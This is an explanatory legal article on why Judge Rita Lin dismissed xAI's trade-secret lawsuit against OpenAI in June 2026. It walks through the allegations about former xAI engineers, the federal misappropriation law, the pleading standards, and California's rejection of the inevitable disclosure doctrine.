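# Why Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI in June 2026

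## The dispute between xAI and OpenAI

On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of taking its trade secrets through employees OpenAI had recruited. Lin had dismissed an earlier version in February, but this time she did not give xAI permission to file another.

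xAI had "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knew it was getting, or using, confidential material from people who had worked at xAI, in the wording of Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. That is a ruling about a document. Lin weighed no evidence, and she did not decide whether any xAI code ever reached OpenAI. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), used the looser phrase "failed to show", which might leave a reader picturing a trial. There was none. The account of the June order given here rests on press and legal reporting that quotes it.

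### The companies and the judge

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. He later started xAI, which released a competing chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. The events in dispute took place in the summer of 2025, when the newest version of Grok was Grok 4. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported, but the case keeps the old name.

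Musk and xAI have brought other lawsuits involving OpenAI, based on different claims. Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from being a nonprofit, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, four weeks before Lin's decision. xAI has also sued Apple, alleging that it conspired with OpenAI to hold back rival services. OpenAI treats all the suits as one campaign, and after each of Lin's two dismissals it called the trade-secret suit "yet another front" in Musk's harassment of the company.

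Lin is a federal trial judge in San Francisco. She is also hearing xAI's separate lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, so she knew a good deal about the alleged thefts before the OpenAI case reached her.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI claims that nearly everything it develops qualifies. Its *Complaint* (2025) against Li lists model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, tuning methods, system prompts and know-how. xAI sued both Li and OpenAI under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The statute forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using another's trade secret under the conditions the statute sets.

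### Who left, and what xAI alleges they took

In the summer of 2025, eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI or accepted its offers. xAI called this a "hiring spree" designed to obtain its proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). xAI alleged that OpenAI targeted people who knew xAI's source code or its methods for launching data centres, and induced them to break their confidentiality duties.

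In its formal answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said the departures were part of a wider loss of staff at xAI. It cited the resignations, within a few months, of xAI's general counsel, another senior lawyer, a co-founder who had led engineering, and the chief executive of the social network X. None of them went to OpenAI. OpenAI added that xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. That is a fair point about the industry, but it does not settle what any particular employee took from xAI.

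The allegations focus on three of the eight. OpenAI noted that xAI had named several of the others without alleging that they did anything wrong.

The dispute centers on Xuechen Li, who finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped to develop and train Grok, had access to all of the company's technology, and signed an agreement to keep its information confidential. In June and July 2025, xAI arranged two sales of his shares, worth about $7 million together, and he received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. The company has described the files as its entire code base. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed them before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He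 resigned on 28 July.

xAI alleged in its suit against Li that he had accepted OpenAI's job offer before he resigned. OpenAI gave a different account in its filing, saying it made the offer on 28 July and Li accepted by 1 August, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. If OpenAI's dates are right, the alleged copying took place three days before it made the offer, although Li and OpenAI were already talking. OpenAI later revoked the offer, and Li never started work there.

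xAI alleged that on 24 July, the day before the alleged upload, an OpenAI recruiter told Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link. It added "on information and belief" (meaning that it suspected this but could not state it from its own knowledge) that the link led to a cloud storage location, implying that OpenAI had given Li somewhere to put the code. In its answer, OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails to Li and said the link opened a standard recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, to which Li could not upload anything. OpenAI also denied asking him for code, receiving any, or hearing from him that he had taken it.

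**Jimmy Fraiture**, another engineer, did join OpenAI. xAI alleges that while he still worked at xAI, he used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, to copy source code to a personal laptop. According to OpenAI, xAI's first complaint also alleged that he deleted the copy before he left. If he did, it is harder to explain how the files could have reached OpenAI, though deleting them would not excuse the copying. OpenAI said xAI had not even suggested that the files reached it. Fraiture is not a defendant in the OpenAI case.

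The third is a **senior finance executive** whom xAI did not name. He spent about three months at the company and knew how it builds and runs its data centres, which xAI regards as one of its advantages over rivals. xAI alleged that he quit "as part of a corrupt bargain" to use its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI said that he left because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, that he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after leaving, and that xAI had not accused him of downloading or keeping anything. Judge Lin did not assess either account in her June ruling.

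xAI's amended complaint of October 2025 went further, at least as Beck Reed Riden summarised it: the finance executive allegedly brought a confidential data-centre expansion plan with him, and Fraiture allegedly joined a team doing work similar to his old job. Some caution is in order with that summary. It also has Li opening his personal accounts from OpenAI's network during his "onboarding", which cannot be right for someone who never started there. xAI had itself acknowledged in its first complaint that Li never joined.

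### The separate case against Li

xAI sued Li first, on 28 August 2025, and OpenAI was not a defendant in that suit. Besides misappropriation under the DTSA, xAI accused him of breach of contract, fraud and violating a California law on unauthorised use of computer data.

xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs, and wrote to Li that day to demand the files back. Li met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with his criminal defence lawyer. According to xAI, he admitted aloud and in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. On 18 August he signed a document letting investigators search his devices and accounts. xAI then found that he had changed the password to the most important account on the day its letter arrived. xAI says his lawyer told it that Li did not remember the new password.

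Beck Reed Riden, drawing on Li's court filings, reported that the FBI searched Li and his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and seized phones, computers and notebooks. The authorities told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, which is not the same as being charged.

On 2 September Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that preserves the situation until a court can look more closely. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from having any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI had confirmed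 the deletion of its files.

xAI later attached this order to its amended complaint against OpenAI. It is worth something as support, because Lin did write that the evidence met the standard for emergency relief. But Li's lawyer had conceded early in the hearing that some order would issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), so nobody put xAI's evidence under much strain. And the order concerned what Li had done. It contains no finding about OpenAI's conduct.

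At that hearing, the lawyer was worried about Li's Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Listing the devices and accounts that held xAI's files might give prosecutors evidence against him. On 9 September, Lin ruled that Li had to sit for questioning under oath but could invoke the right question by question. She also let xAI begin demanding evidence from people and companies outside the lawsuit.

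The latest public report on xAI's suit against Li comes from coverage of the June ruling. Claims Journal said that the suit was continuing and that Li has denied wrongdoing. His denial is hard to reconcile with xAI's account of a handwritten confession. The June ruling does not resolve that conflict, since Li was not a party to the OpenAI case.

### The case against OpenAI

xAI said it came upon OpenAI's alleged campaign while it was looking into Li, as Brittain reported in *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*. It filed the second lawsuit on 24 September 2025, less than a month after the first. This one accused OpenAI of misappropriation and unfair competition, and it named no individual employee as a defendant. xAI therefore had to connect the alleged copying to something OpenAI itself was legally responsible for, and over nine months and three complaints that connection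 was what the two sides fought about.

The case never got past its opening stage, which begins when the plaintiff files a *complaint* setting out the facts it alleges and the legal claims it bases on them. The defendant can respond with a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint states no valid claim even if its facts are true. If the judge lets the case proceed, the next stage is *discovery*, when each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. If the judge finds the complaint inadequate, the judge may grant *leave to amend*, which is permission to file a corrected one. After a dismissal *with prejudice*, the plaintiff can appeal but cannot bring the same claim again.

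The main dates are these:

- **24 September 2025.** xAI files its original complaint. OpenAI answers on 2 October and moves to dismiss on the same day, as its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), announced.
- **October 2025.** xAI files its first amended complaint, a longer document with exhibits. OpenAI's motion had attacked the original version, so it falls away and OpenAI has to begin again.
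- **24 February 2026.** Lin dismisses the first amended complaint with leave to amend. xAI has until 17 March to refile and may not add new claims, as Schrager reported in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.
- **9 March 2026.** Lin refuses xAI's request to pause the case for six months while it investigates, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).
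- **17 March 2026.** xAI files its second amended complaint, which concentrates on Li and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.
- **15 June 2026.** Lin dismisses the second amended complaint with prejudice. In her view xAI had recast "routine" parts of hiring as efforts to obtain secrets, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).
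- **July 2026.** xAI appeals to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The notice was public by 13 July, the date of MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

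## What the law requires a complaint to say

Lin judged both amended complaints by the same rules. The DTSA defines what a company must have done to be liable, and two Supreme Court decisions set how much factual detail a plaintiff must supply to reach discovery.

A plaintiff suing under the DTSA must allege that it owns a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. OpenAI stated the test this way in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), citing a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision, *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing about Apple's trade-secret claims, instead includes the protective measures in the definition of a trade secret and lists harm as a separate element.

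The counting made no difference to xAI, because the outcome depended on whether OpenAI had misappropriated its secrets, however well xAI described them. The statutory definition of a trade secret expressly covers "programs, or codes". xAI had also backed its October 2025 complaint with employees' confidentiality agreements and a description of its security, which included limits on access to Grok's code and monitoring for unusual downloads, as Beck Reed Riden reported. OpenAI did question whether some of the information was legally secret, pointing out, for instance, that the finance executive had used "secret sauce" to describe xAI's data-centre team, which is not a trade secret.

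### The definition of misappropriation

Section 1839(5) of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), defines misappropriation in two branches, one for acquiring a trade secret and another for disclosing or using it. Suppose an engineer leaves one battery maker for a rival, and the rival ends up with the first company's recipe for a coating.

Acquiring the recipe is misappropriation if the person acquiring it "knows or has reason to know" that someone obtained it by improper means. A company counts as a person here. The rival could therefore be liable for accepting a recipe it knew the engineer had stolen, even if it never used the recipe to coat a battery. It could also be liable if it didn't know but had reason to, for example because every page of the file carried the first company's name and the word "confidential". What counts as acquiring a secret became an issue in the June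 ruling.

Under the other branch, it is misappropriation to disclose or use the recipe without the owner's express or implied consent, provided that the person doing so meets one of these conditions:

- The person used improper means to learn the secret. This covers the engineer, if he stole the recipe.
- The person knew or had reason to know that the secret came from or through someone who had used improper means. This covers the rival, if it uses the stolen recipe.
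- The person knew or had reason to know that the secret was acquired in circumstances that created a duty to protect it. This covers an engineer who learned the recipe honestly in his old job, under a confidentiality agreement, and then uses it in the new one.
- The person knew or had reason to know that the secret came from or through someone who owed the owner such a duty. This covers the rival again, if the engineer took no files and passed the recipe on from memory.
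- The person knew or had reason to know that the information was a trade secret and had arrived by accident or mistake, and knew this before materially changing position (for instance, by building a factory around it). A misaddressed email is the obvious case.

In *Attia v. Google* (2020), which Lin quoted in this case, the Ninth Circuit summarized misappropriation as acquiring a secret while knowing that someone got it improperly, or disclosing or using it without consent. This summary omits the statute's conditions on disclosure and use, which matter a great deal for a company in OpenAI's position. A new employer that gets a secret through an employee is liable for its own use of the secret only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the secret came from. It must have that knowledge at the time of the disclosure or use, so a company that received a secret innocently could become liable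 if it kept using it after the owner's lawyers wrote to explain where it came from.

OpenAI relied on a reading of the law that requires slightly more. In *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi* (2020), a federal court in California held that a company that gets a secret from someone other than its owner is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, both that the information was a trade secret and that the person passing it on had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidentiality. An interviewer can easily hear a clever idea from a candidate without knowing either of these things.

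Section 1839(6) defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". An engineer who copies files in violation of his confidentiality agreement has used improper means, and so has a company that persuades him to do it. The definition excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it), independent derivation, and any other lawful means of acquisition. If OpenAI's engineers developed one of xAI's methods on their own, they misappropriated nothing, however closely the results matched. Recruiting a competitor's staff is not among the improper means listed.

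### How a company becomes liable

The engineer is clearly liable for stealing the recipe, but his new employer is a separate legal person, so the plaintiff must connect it to what he did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) describes the ways to do this. In the notice, dated 30 January 2026, Lin gave her tentative views before the hearing on the first amended complaint so that the lawyers knew what to argue about.

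One way to hold a company liable is to show that the company itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Companies act through people, so the plaintiff must allege facts suggesting that the secret reached someone at the company or went into its work. The plaintiff must also allege facts about what the company knew. OpenAI cited *Carr v. AutoNation* (2018), in which a federal court in California dismissed a claim over a business plan. The plaintiff had not alleged specifically what should have alerted the defendant that another company had the plan wrongfully.

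A company can also be liable for inducement, meaning that it told or encouraged someone to take or reveal the secret. Lin treated this as a form of direct liability, which makes sense because the plaintiff is complaining about the company's own act. The person never has to work for the company, which was important for xAI because Li never started at OpenAI. But the plaintiff must allege facts about the encouragement. Beck Reed Riden suggested that a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material would be enough, as would a job offer that depended on handing it over.

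A generous salary is not usually enough to suggest that an employer encouraged new hires to take trade secrets. In *Arthur J. Gallagher v. Tarantino* (2020), the plaintiff alleged that a competitor had directed departing employees to take trade secrets and had structured their pay to reward it. The court found no specific facts to support the alleged directive, and thought the pay looked rational on its face. OpenAI made the same argument about its offers to Li and Fraiture. AI researchers are expensive, and xAI had also offered the two men millions of dollars in cash and shares. The argument seems right, although a payment well above the market rate, or one that fell due when files arrived, would be stronger evidence.

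The remaining basis for a claim is vicarious liability, an employer's legal responsibility for what its employees do within their jobs. Lin drew on her July 2025 decision in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, where the claim against the new employer survived. The plaintiff must allege that the new employer used the stolen secrets, or that the employee used them after joining. Stealing them for the new employer's benefit before joining is not enough. The employee's use must fall within the scope of the job and be meant at least partly to benefit the employer, "though the employer may forbid it".

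Those last words mean that a company can be vicariously liable for something it prohibited, so a plaintiff who alleges vicarious liability has less need to show what management knew. But the plaintiff must still allege that the employee used the secrets on the job, which can be just as hard. OpenAI cited *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), in which the plaintiff alleged that a former employee had downloaded thousands of files, erased the traces and not returned the files before starting work at a competitor. The competitor would not confirm that it had screened or investigated him. The court still dismissed the claim against the competitor, because none of this supported an inference that he had taken, used or disclosed the secrets after he became its employee.

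### Possible and plausible

The federal rules require only "a short and plain statement of the claim". In one antitrust case, the Supreme Court considered how much that statement must contain. Telephone and internet customers had sued the large regional telephone companies, alleging that they had conspired to keep out new competitors and stay off one another's territory. The customers relied mainly on the companies' similar behavior. An appeals court let the case continue because it could not rule out that they would prove collusion.

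The Supreme Court reversed. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Souter (2007) wrote that the similar behaviour was consistent with a conspiracy but equally consistent with each company pursuing its own interests. A plaintiff has to allege enough facts to *suggest* the wrong, and reciting the legal elements of a claim "will not do". Souter was partly concerned about the cost of discovery, which can be so high that a defendant will pay to settle a groundless claim. He wanted courts to catch such claims before the parties had spent much money.

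Two years later the Court applied the same standard outside antitrust, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the attacks of September 11, had sued senior US officials over his treatment. Under Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, reprinted in part in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, judges can begin by setting aside statements that are only conclusions. They then assume that the remaining factual allegations are true and ask whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The facts must show "more than a sheer possibility" of liability. A judge sets a conclusory allegation aside because it contains no facts to assess. Jones Day's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) stressed that this does not mean the judge finds the allegation far-fetched.

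The battery makers can illustrate the difference. The first company might allege:

> On information and belief, the defendant induced the engineer to steal the plaintiff's trade secrets.

Or it might allege:

> On 3 May the defendant's head of research wrote to the engineer, "Bring the coating recipe when you start." The engineer copied the recipe that night.

A judge can disregard the first version because it only restates the legal test. In the second, the judge must assume that the head of research sent the message, even if the defendant swears no such message exists, and can easily infer inducement from it.

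Most real complaints fall somewhere in between. Suppose the plaintiff knows only that the head of research wrote to the engineer several times that week, and that the engineer copied the recipe on the Thursday. The judge has to accept those facts. But employers routinely write to candidates, so the messages are also what one would expect if nothing improper had happened. Without more facts, the claim is possible but not plausible. As OpenAI noted, citing *Menzel v. Scholastic* (2018), plaintiffs who plead "on information and belief" still need underlying facts that make the inference plausible.

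This standard is not supposed to be a test of probability. Souter wrote that a well-pleaded complaint may proceed even if the judge thinks success "very remote and unlikely". But Kennedy told judges to draw on their "experience and common sense", and judges will find it hard to compare a guilty explanation with an innocent one without forming some view of which is more likely. In a close case, two careful judges could read the same complaint differently.

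### Why California law matters to a federal claim

xAI brought its trade-secret claim under a federal statute, so California's own trade-secret act did not supply the definition of misappropriation. California law still had an influence, because it affects what judges there are willing to infer when someone changes jobs.

In many other states, a company can invoke a doctrine called *inevitable disclosure*. It holds that an employee who knows a former employer's secrets and takes a similar job with a close competitor will end up using them, whether or not he means to. In the best-known example, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a PepsiCo manager for six months from working for Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. PepsiCo did not claim that he or Quaker had stolen anything.

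A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Doug Whyte had handled sales to Home Depot for the lock maker Schlage, and left to do much the same work for its rival Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a noncompete agreement. Schlage accused him of keeping confidential files and lying about it, which he denied. When a court ordered him to return what he had, he handed over shredded documents and destroyed disks.

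The appeals judges had "serious concerns" about the evidence, according to the lawyer Tyler Paetkau in FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*. But the trial judge had resolved the conflicting accounts in Whyte's favour, and the appeals judges would not accept inevitable disclosure as a substitute for proof. They called the doctrine an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", which would have given Schlage a restriction that Whyte never agreed to.

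Such a restriction is especially unwelcome in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids most contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade. The section now directs courts to strike down employment noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*).

Congress partly accommodated this policy in the DTSA. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3), a court may not issue an injunction that prevents someone from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Nor may the injunction conflict with state laws that protect the freedom to work. These provisions limit what a court can order, but they do not cover whether a judge reading a complaint may infer from a person's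 new job that he is using his former employer's secrets.

Not every California rule applies to a federal claim. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the DTSA does not require plaintiffs to identify their secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, as state law does, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Went Too Far Striking Trade Secrets Claims, 9th Cir. Says* (2025). But federal judges in northern California have largely followed the state on inevitable disclosure. OpenAI cited *Valeo v. Nvidia*, also from August 2025, which rejected the inference of inevitable disclosure even for an employee who had taken one of his former employer's documents. Courts elsewhere can be more receptive to the doctrine under the same federal statute. JD Supra described an Illinois case, *Molon Motor*, as support for using it in DTSA suits, and noted how much it helps plaintiffs who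 have not yet had discovery. Because xAI sued in San Francisco, it needed facts about what OpenAI or its new employees had done.

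## The February 2026 dismissal and the chance to refile

Lin did not find those facts in xAI's first amended complaint. On 30 January, in a four-page notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion to dismiss in full but would let xAI try again. She asked the lawyers to respond to her reasoning in person on 3 February and told them not to file written responses.

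At the hearing, xAI's lawyers tried to change Lin's mind by arguing that the allegations about individual employees were enough if she considered them together, as a "whole gestalt" (Atkins, 2026, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*). They also said that until discovery they would not have evidence of OpenAI urging anyone to steal, Schrager reported.

Lin was not persuaded, and on 24 February she dismissed the complaint in a 15-page order that repeats much of the notice's reasoning, in places almost word for word. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quoted her observation that xAI had pointed instead to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time". Lin thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees",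 but OpenAI was the only defendant in this case.

### Whether OpenAI received the secrets or encouraged the copying

Lin found no "nonconclusory allegations that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed, or used xAI's trade secrets" (Belanger, 2026, *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*). According to the October summary by Beck Reed Riden, xAI had alleged that OpenAI built xAI's methods into its own training systems and made them more efficient. If the complaint was worded that way, Lin must have treated the allegation as a conclusion without supporting facts.

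xAI was more specific about one occasion. It alleged that Li had disclosed its secrets in a presentation while interviewing at OpenAI. OpenAI, answering the original complaint, denied that any such presentation had taken place on the date xAI gave, 13 July 2025. Lin had to assume that it had. Her difficulty was with what OpenAI knew: xAI had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI recognised the information as an xAI trade secret, or realised that Li had obtained it improperly.

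xAI's main theory was inducement. It had no message in which anyone at OpenAI asked for code, so it relied on the circumstances in which Li and Fraiture had allegedly copied it.

The same OpenAI recruiter dealt with both men and wrote to both on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI admitted that she was in touch with both by 17 July and sometimes used Signal with Fraiture. The shared recruiter suggests very little, since a company might well assign one person to several AI engineers whether or not it wanted their employer's code. Her use of Signal is a bit more suggestive, because someone asking for stolen files would want to keep the request private. But people also use Signal for ordinary conversations, and OpenAI said that xAI had its own staff use personal messaging apps for work.

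xAI also alleged that the recruiter sent Li a cloud link the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI said the link led to recruiting paperwork. Lin could not simply accept that explanation, but she did not need to, because by xAI's own account Li uploaded the code to a personal account rather than to the location in the link. Belanger reported that Li had connected this account to ChatGPT. Connecting files to a chatbot does not necessarily show them to the engineers who build it, however, and Beck Reed Riden noted that xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the secrets.

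The most disputed message was "nw!", which the recruiter allegedly sent Li four hours after he downloaded the source code. xAI read it as "no way!", an excited reply to the news that he had the files. OpenAI said it meant "no worries", and Lin noted the disagreement in a footnote. She had to draw reasonable inferences in xAI's favour at this stage, but she found that the message did not help xAI enough even on xAI's reading. The main reason, given in the January notice, was that "nw!" was a reaction to "an unknown statement by Li". xAI could quote the reply but not what Li had said to prompt it. The message also came too late to have encouraged the download, although it might suggest that the recruiter knew about it, which OpenAI denied.

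The timing was better for xAI in Li's case than in Fraiture's. OpenAI said it made Li an offer three days after he allegedly copied the code. In its original complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with Li's presentation and "strung Li along" until he took the code. That would explain the timing, but so would an ordinary hiring process that happened to end that week. Fraiture had accepted his offer by 30 July and allegedly copied the code the next day. If OpenAI had made the job depend on the code, one would expect him to have copied it before he got the offer. Lin wrote that, apart from the shared recruiter, xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI encouraged Fraiture.

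Judge Lin also considered the pattern as a whole. She accepted that several employees had taken confidential information at about the same time, before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been messaging the same recruiter on an encrypted app. But she found that, without more, these allegations were "insufficient to support a plausible inference that OpenAI encouraged the alleged theft."

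xAI was right that facts can mean more together than apart. If one engineer copies his employer's code on the way to a competitor, he may well have his own reasons. If two do it within a week, after talking to the same recruiter, coincidence is a little harder to believe. But most of what xAI had put together was evidence against the engineers. People sometimes take files when they leave a job, to keep a record of their work or to be more useful in the next one. When several people leave for the same company in one summer, more than one of them might do this without anyone there asking. xAI needed at least one fact that would be surprising unless OpenAI had encouraged the copying.

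Lin's strictness had precedent in the same district, though a more generous judge might have thought that "nw!" and the timing of Li's offer justified a look at the recruiter's messages. OpenAI's motion against the original complaint cited *CleanFish v. Sims* (2020), in which a seafood company alleged that suppliers had "continuously communicated" with an employee who was taking its secrets to start a competing business. The court dismissed the claim against the suppliers because the contact had an innocent explanation and did not show that they knew about the theft. xAI could fairly reply that only OpenAI had the rest of the messages, but Lin did not accept that as a reason to require less of the complaint.

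### Whether anyone used the secrets at OpenAI

For vicarious liability, xAI had to allege that an employee had used its secrets in his job at OpenAI, but it did not have to show that OpenAI had encouraged him. Li had never worked at OpenAI, so Fraiture was the strongest remaining candidate for this claim.

xAI alleged that, besides the source code, Fraiture took a recording of a company meeting. In it Musk discussed xAI's future plans, product roadmap and commercial contracts, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Fraiture started at OpenAI on 2 September, about a month after the alleged copying. Lin presumed that his new role was similar to his old one. Even so, she did not think she could reasonably infer that he "actually used those trade secrets at OpenAI", in the words that Nathan and colleagues quote from her order. Fraiture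 has said that he deleted the material before he started, Belanger reported, but Lin's reasoning did not depend on believing him.

One of her reasons was that inferring use from the copying would "undercut the well-established principle that mere possession of trade secrets" is not misappropriation. Beck Reed Riden traced the principle to a California appeals court's decision in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010). The principle would not necessarily protect Fraiture, who allegedly acquired the code improperly, which is presumably why Lin said that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. But he allegedly copied the code while he still worked for xAI. To hold OpenAI responsible for him, xAI had to allege that he did something with the code after he joined OpenAI.

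The other reason was practical. If copying files before starting a job were enough to suggest using them in it, companies would risk a lawsuit whenever they hired someone who had taken files from a previous employer, even if they neither knew about the theft beforehand nor approved it afterwards. Lin had called this "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession" in her January notice.

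Her concern makes more sense given that vicarious liability can reach even an employer that forbade the use. OpenAI said it requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use confidential information from previous jobs, but such an agreement would not necessarily protect it. Much of an innocent employer's protection comes from the requirement that someone used the secrets at work. If a judge assumes that use, the employer could be drawn into discovery over something a new employee did before he arrived.

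Seven months earlier, Lin had let a trade-secret claim against a former employee's new company go ahead in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*. OpenAI's motion explained how that case differed. Flexport had alleged that the former employee retained its secrets, that his new company launched competing products at an "incredible" speed, and that one product had functions similar to those of the allegedly stolen source code. Although outsiders can see a company's products, xAI had pointed to no comparable change in anything OpenAI released after Fraiture joined.

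xAI's allegations about the other six employees did not help its case. Its case about the finance executive rested partly on his reply when xAI contacted him about confidentiality after he left. He allegedly answered with an obscenity and told the company to leave him alone. Lin observed that people can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons. xAI also said that he had no experience with AI data centres before he joined the company, implying that whatever he knew about them at OpenAI must have come from xAI. Lin did not think this suggested that he had used xAI's secrets, because he could have learned a good deal there that was not secret. Drawing the inference from his background alone would also come close to the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which California rejects. Belanger suggested that xAI might have done better with evidence that OpenAI's data-centre strategy had suddenly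 come to resemble xAI's.

According to Courthouse News Service, two more employees admitted keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices and later sharing information from them with an unidentified third party. In the January notice, Lin questioned whether the information included trade secrets, and whether the two had shared it as part of their jobs and for OpenAI's benefit. Another employee tried to open an internal xAI document about data-centre optimisation after he had started at OpenAI. The timing fit xAI's claim against OpenAI, but he could not open the document. xAI alleged only that the remaining two had changed jobs.

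### How the restraining order against Li worked against xAI

xAI's strongest allegations of theft were about Li, and xAI was partly responsible for the fact that he never started at OpenAI. Belanger wrote that the restraining order xAI had won against him led OpenAI to withdraw its job offer. OpenAI's answer admits the withdrawal without explaining it, so the order may not have been the only cause.

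Beck Reed Riden said the restraining order "cut both ways". It helped keep Li out of OpenAI, which also prevented xAI from arguing that he had used the stolen code there. The firm advised lawyers to keep this in mind when deciding what to ask a court for and when.

xAI seems to have had no better option than to seek an emergency order. It believed that an engineer with a copy of its entire code base was about to start work at its main competitor, and emergency orders are meant for such situations. Letting him start so that it could bring a stronger lawsuit later would have risked the harm xAI was suing to prevent. His employment alone would not have been enough anyway, because xAI would still have had to allege that he used the code at OpenAI, which it had not managed to do for Fraiture.

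The order did not affect the claims that OpenAI had induced Li to take the code or had knowingly received secrets from him. Both could have happened while OpenAI was recruiting him.

### The state unfair-competition claim

xAI also sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. It accused OpenAI of "neutralizing xAI's innovations" and forcing it to compete against its own trade secrets.

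In the January notice, Lin said that California's trade-secret act barred the unfair-competition claim. The act "provides the exclusive civil remedy for conduct falling within its terms", so a plaintiff cannot relabel misappropriation as unfair competition and sue for it under another state law. OpenAI had argued that the bar applies even when the plaintiff, like xAI, has not sued under the act. xAI replied that OpenAI had also harmed competition by poaching its staff. Lin answered that xAI had objected to the poaching only as a way for OpenAI to get xAI's secrets and had given no other reason why the hiring was anticompetitive.

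Schrager's account of the February order gives a simpler ground for dismissing the claim, which is that it relied on inadequate misappropriation allegations. xAI might hope to fix that problem by alleging better facts, but those would not help if the state act had displaced the claim altogether.

### What xAI could change

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to correct its complaint, and later refused to extend the deadline. xAI could not add new claims or parties without further permission, "or otherwise change the allegations except to correct the identified deficiencies". Lin had said that xAI might have claims against some of its former employees, but xAI had to improve its case against OpenAI and could not simply add Fraiture as a defendant and continue the case against him.

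Sarah Tishler, who wrote the Beck Reed Riden analyses, told Belanger that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. That asks for more than the statute does, since use is only one basis for liability. xAI therefore had several ways to repair its complaint, any one of which might have been enough:

- **A request.** xAI could allege that someone at OpenAI had asked Li or Fraiture for confidential material, or had made a job offer depend on it.
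- **Receipt with knowledge.** It could allege that particular secrets had reached someone at OpenAI who had reason to know that the source had no right to share them.
- **Use.** It could allege that Fraiture or another new employee had used the secrets at work, or that something in OpenAI's products or internal systems appeared to come from xAI.

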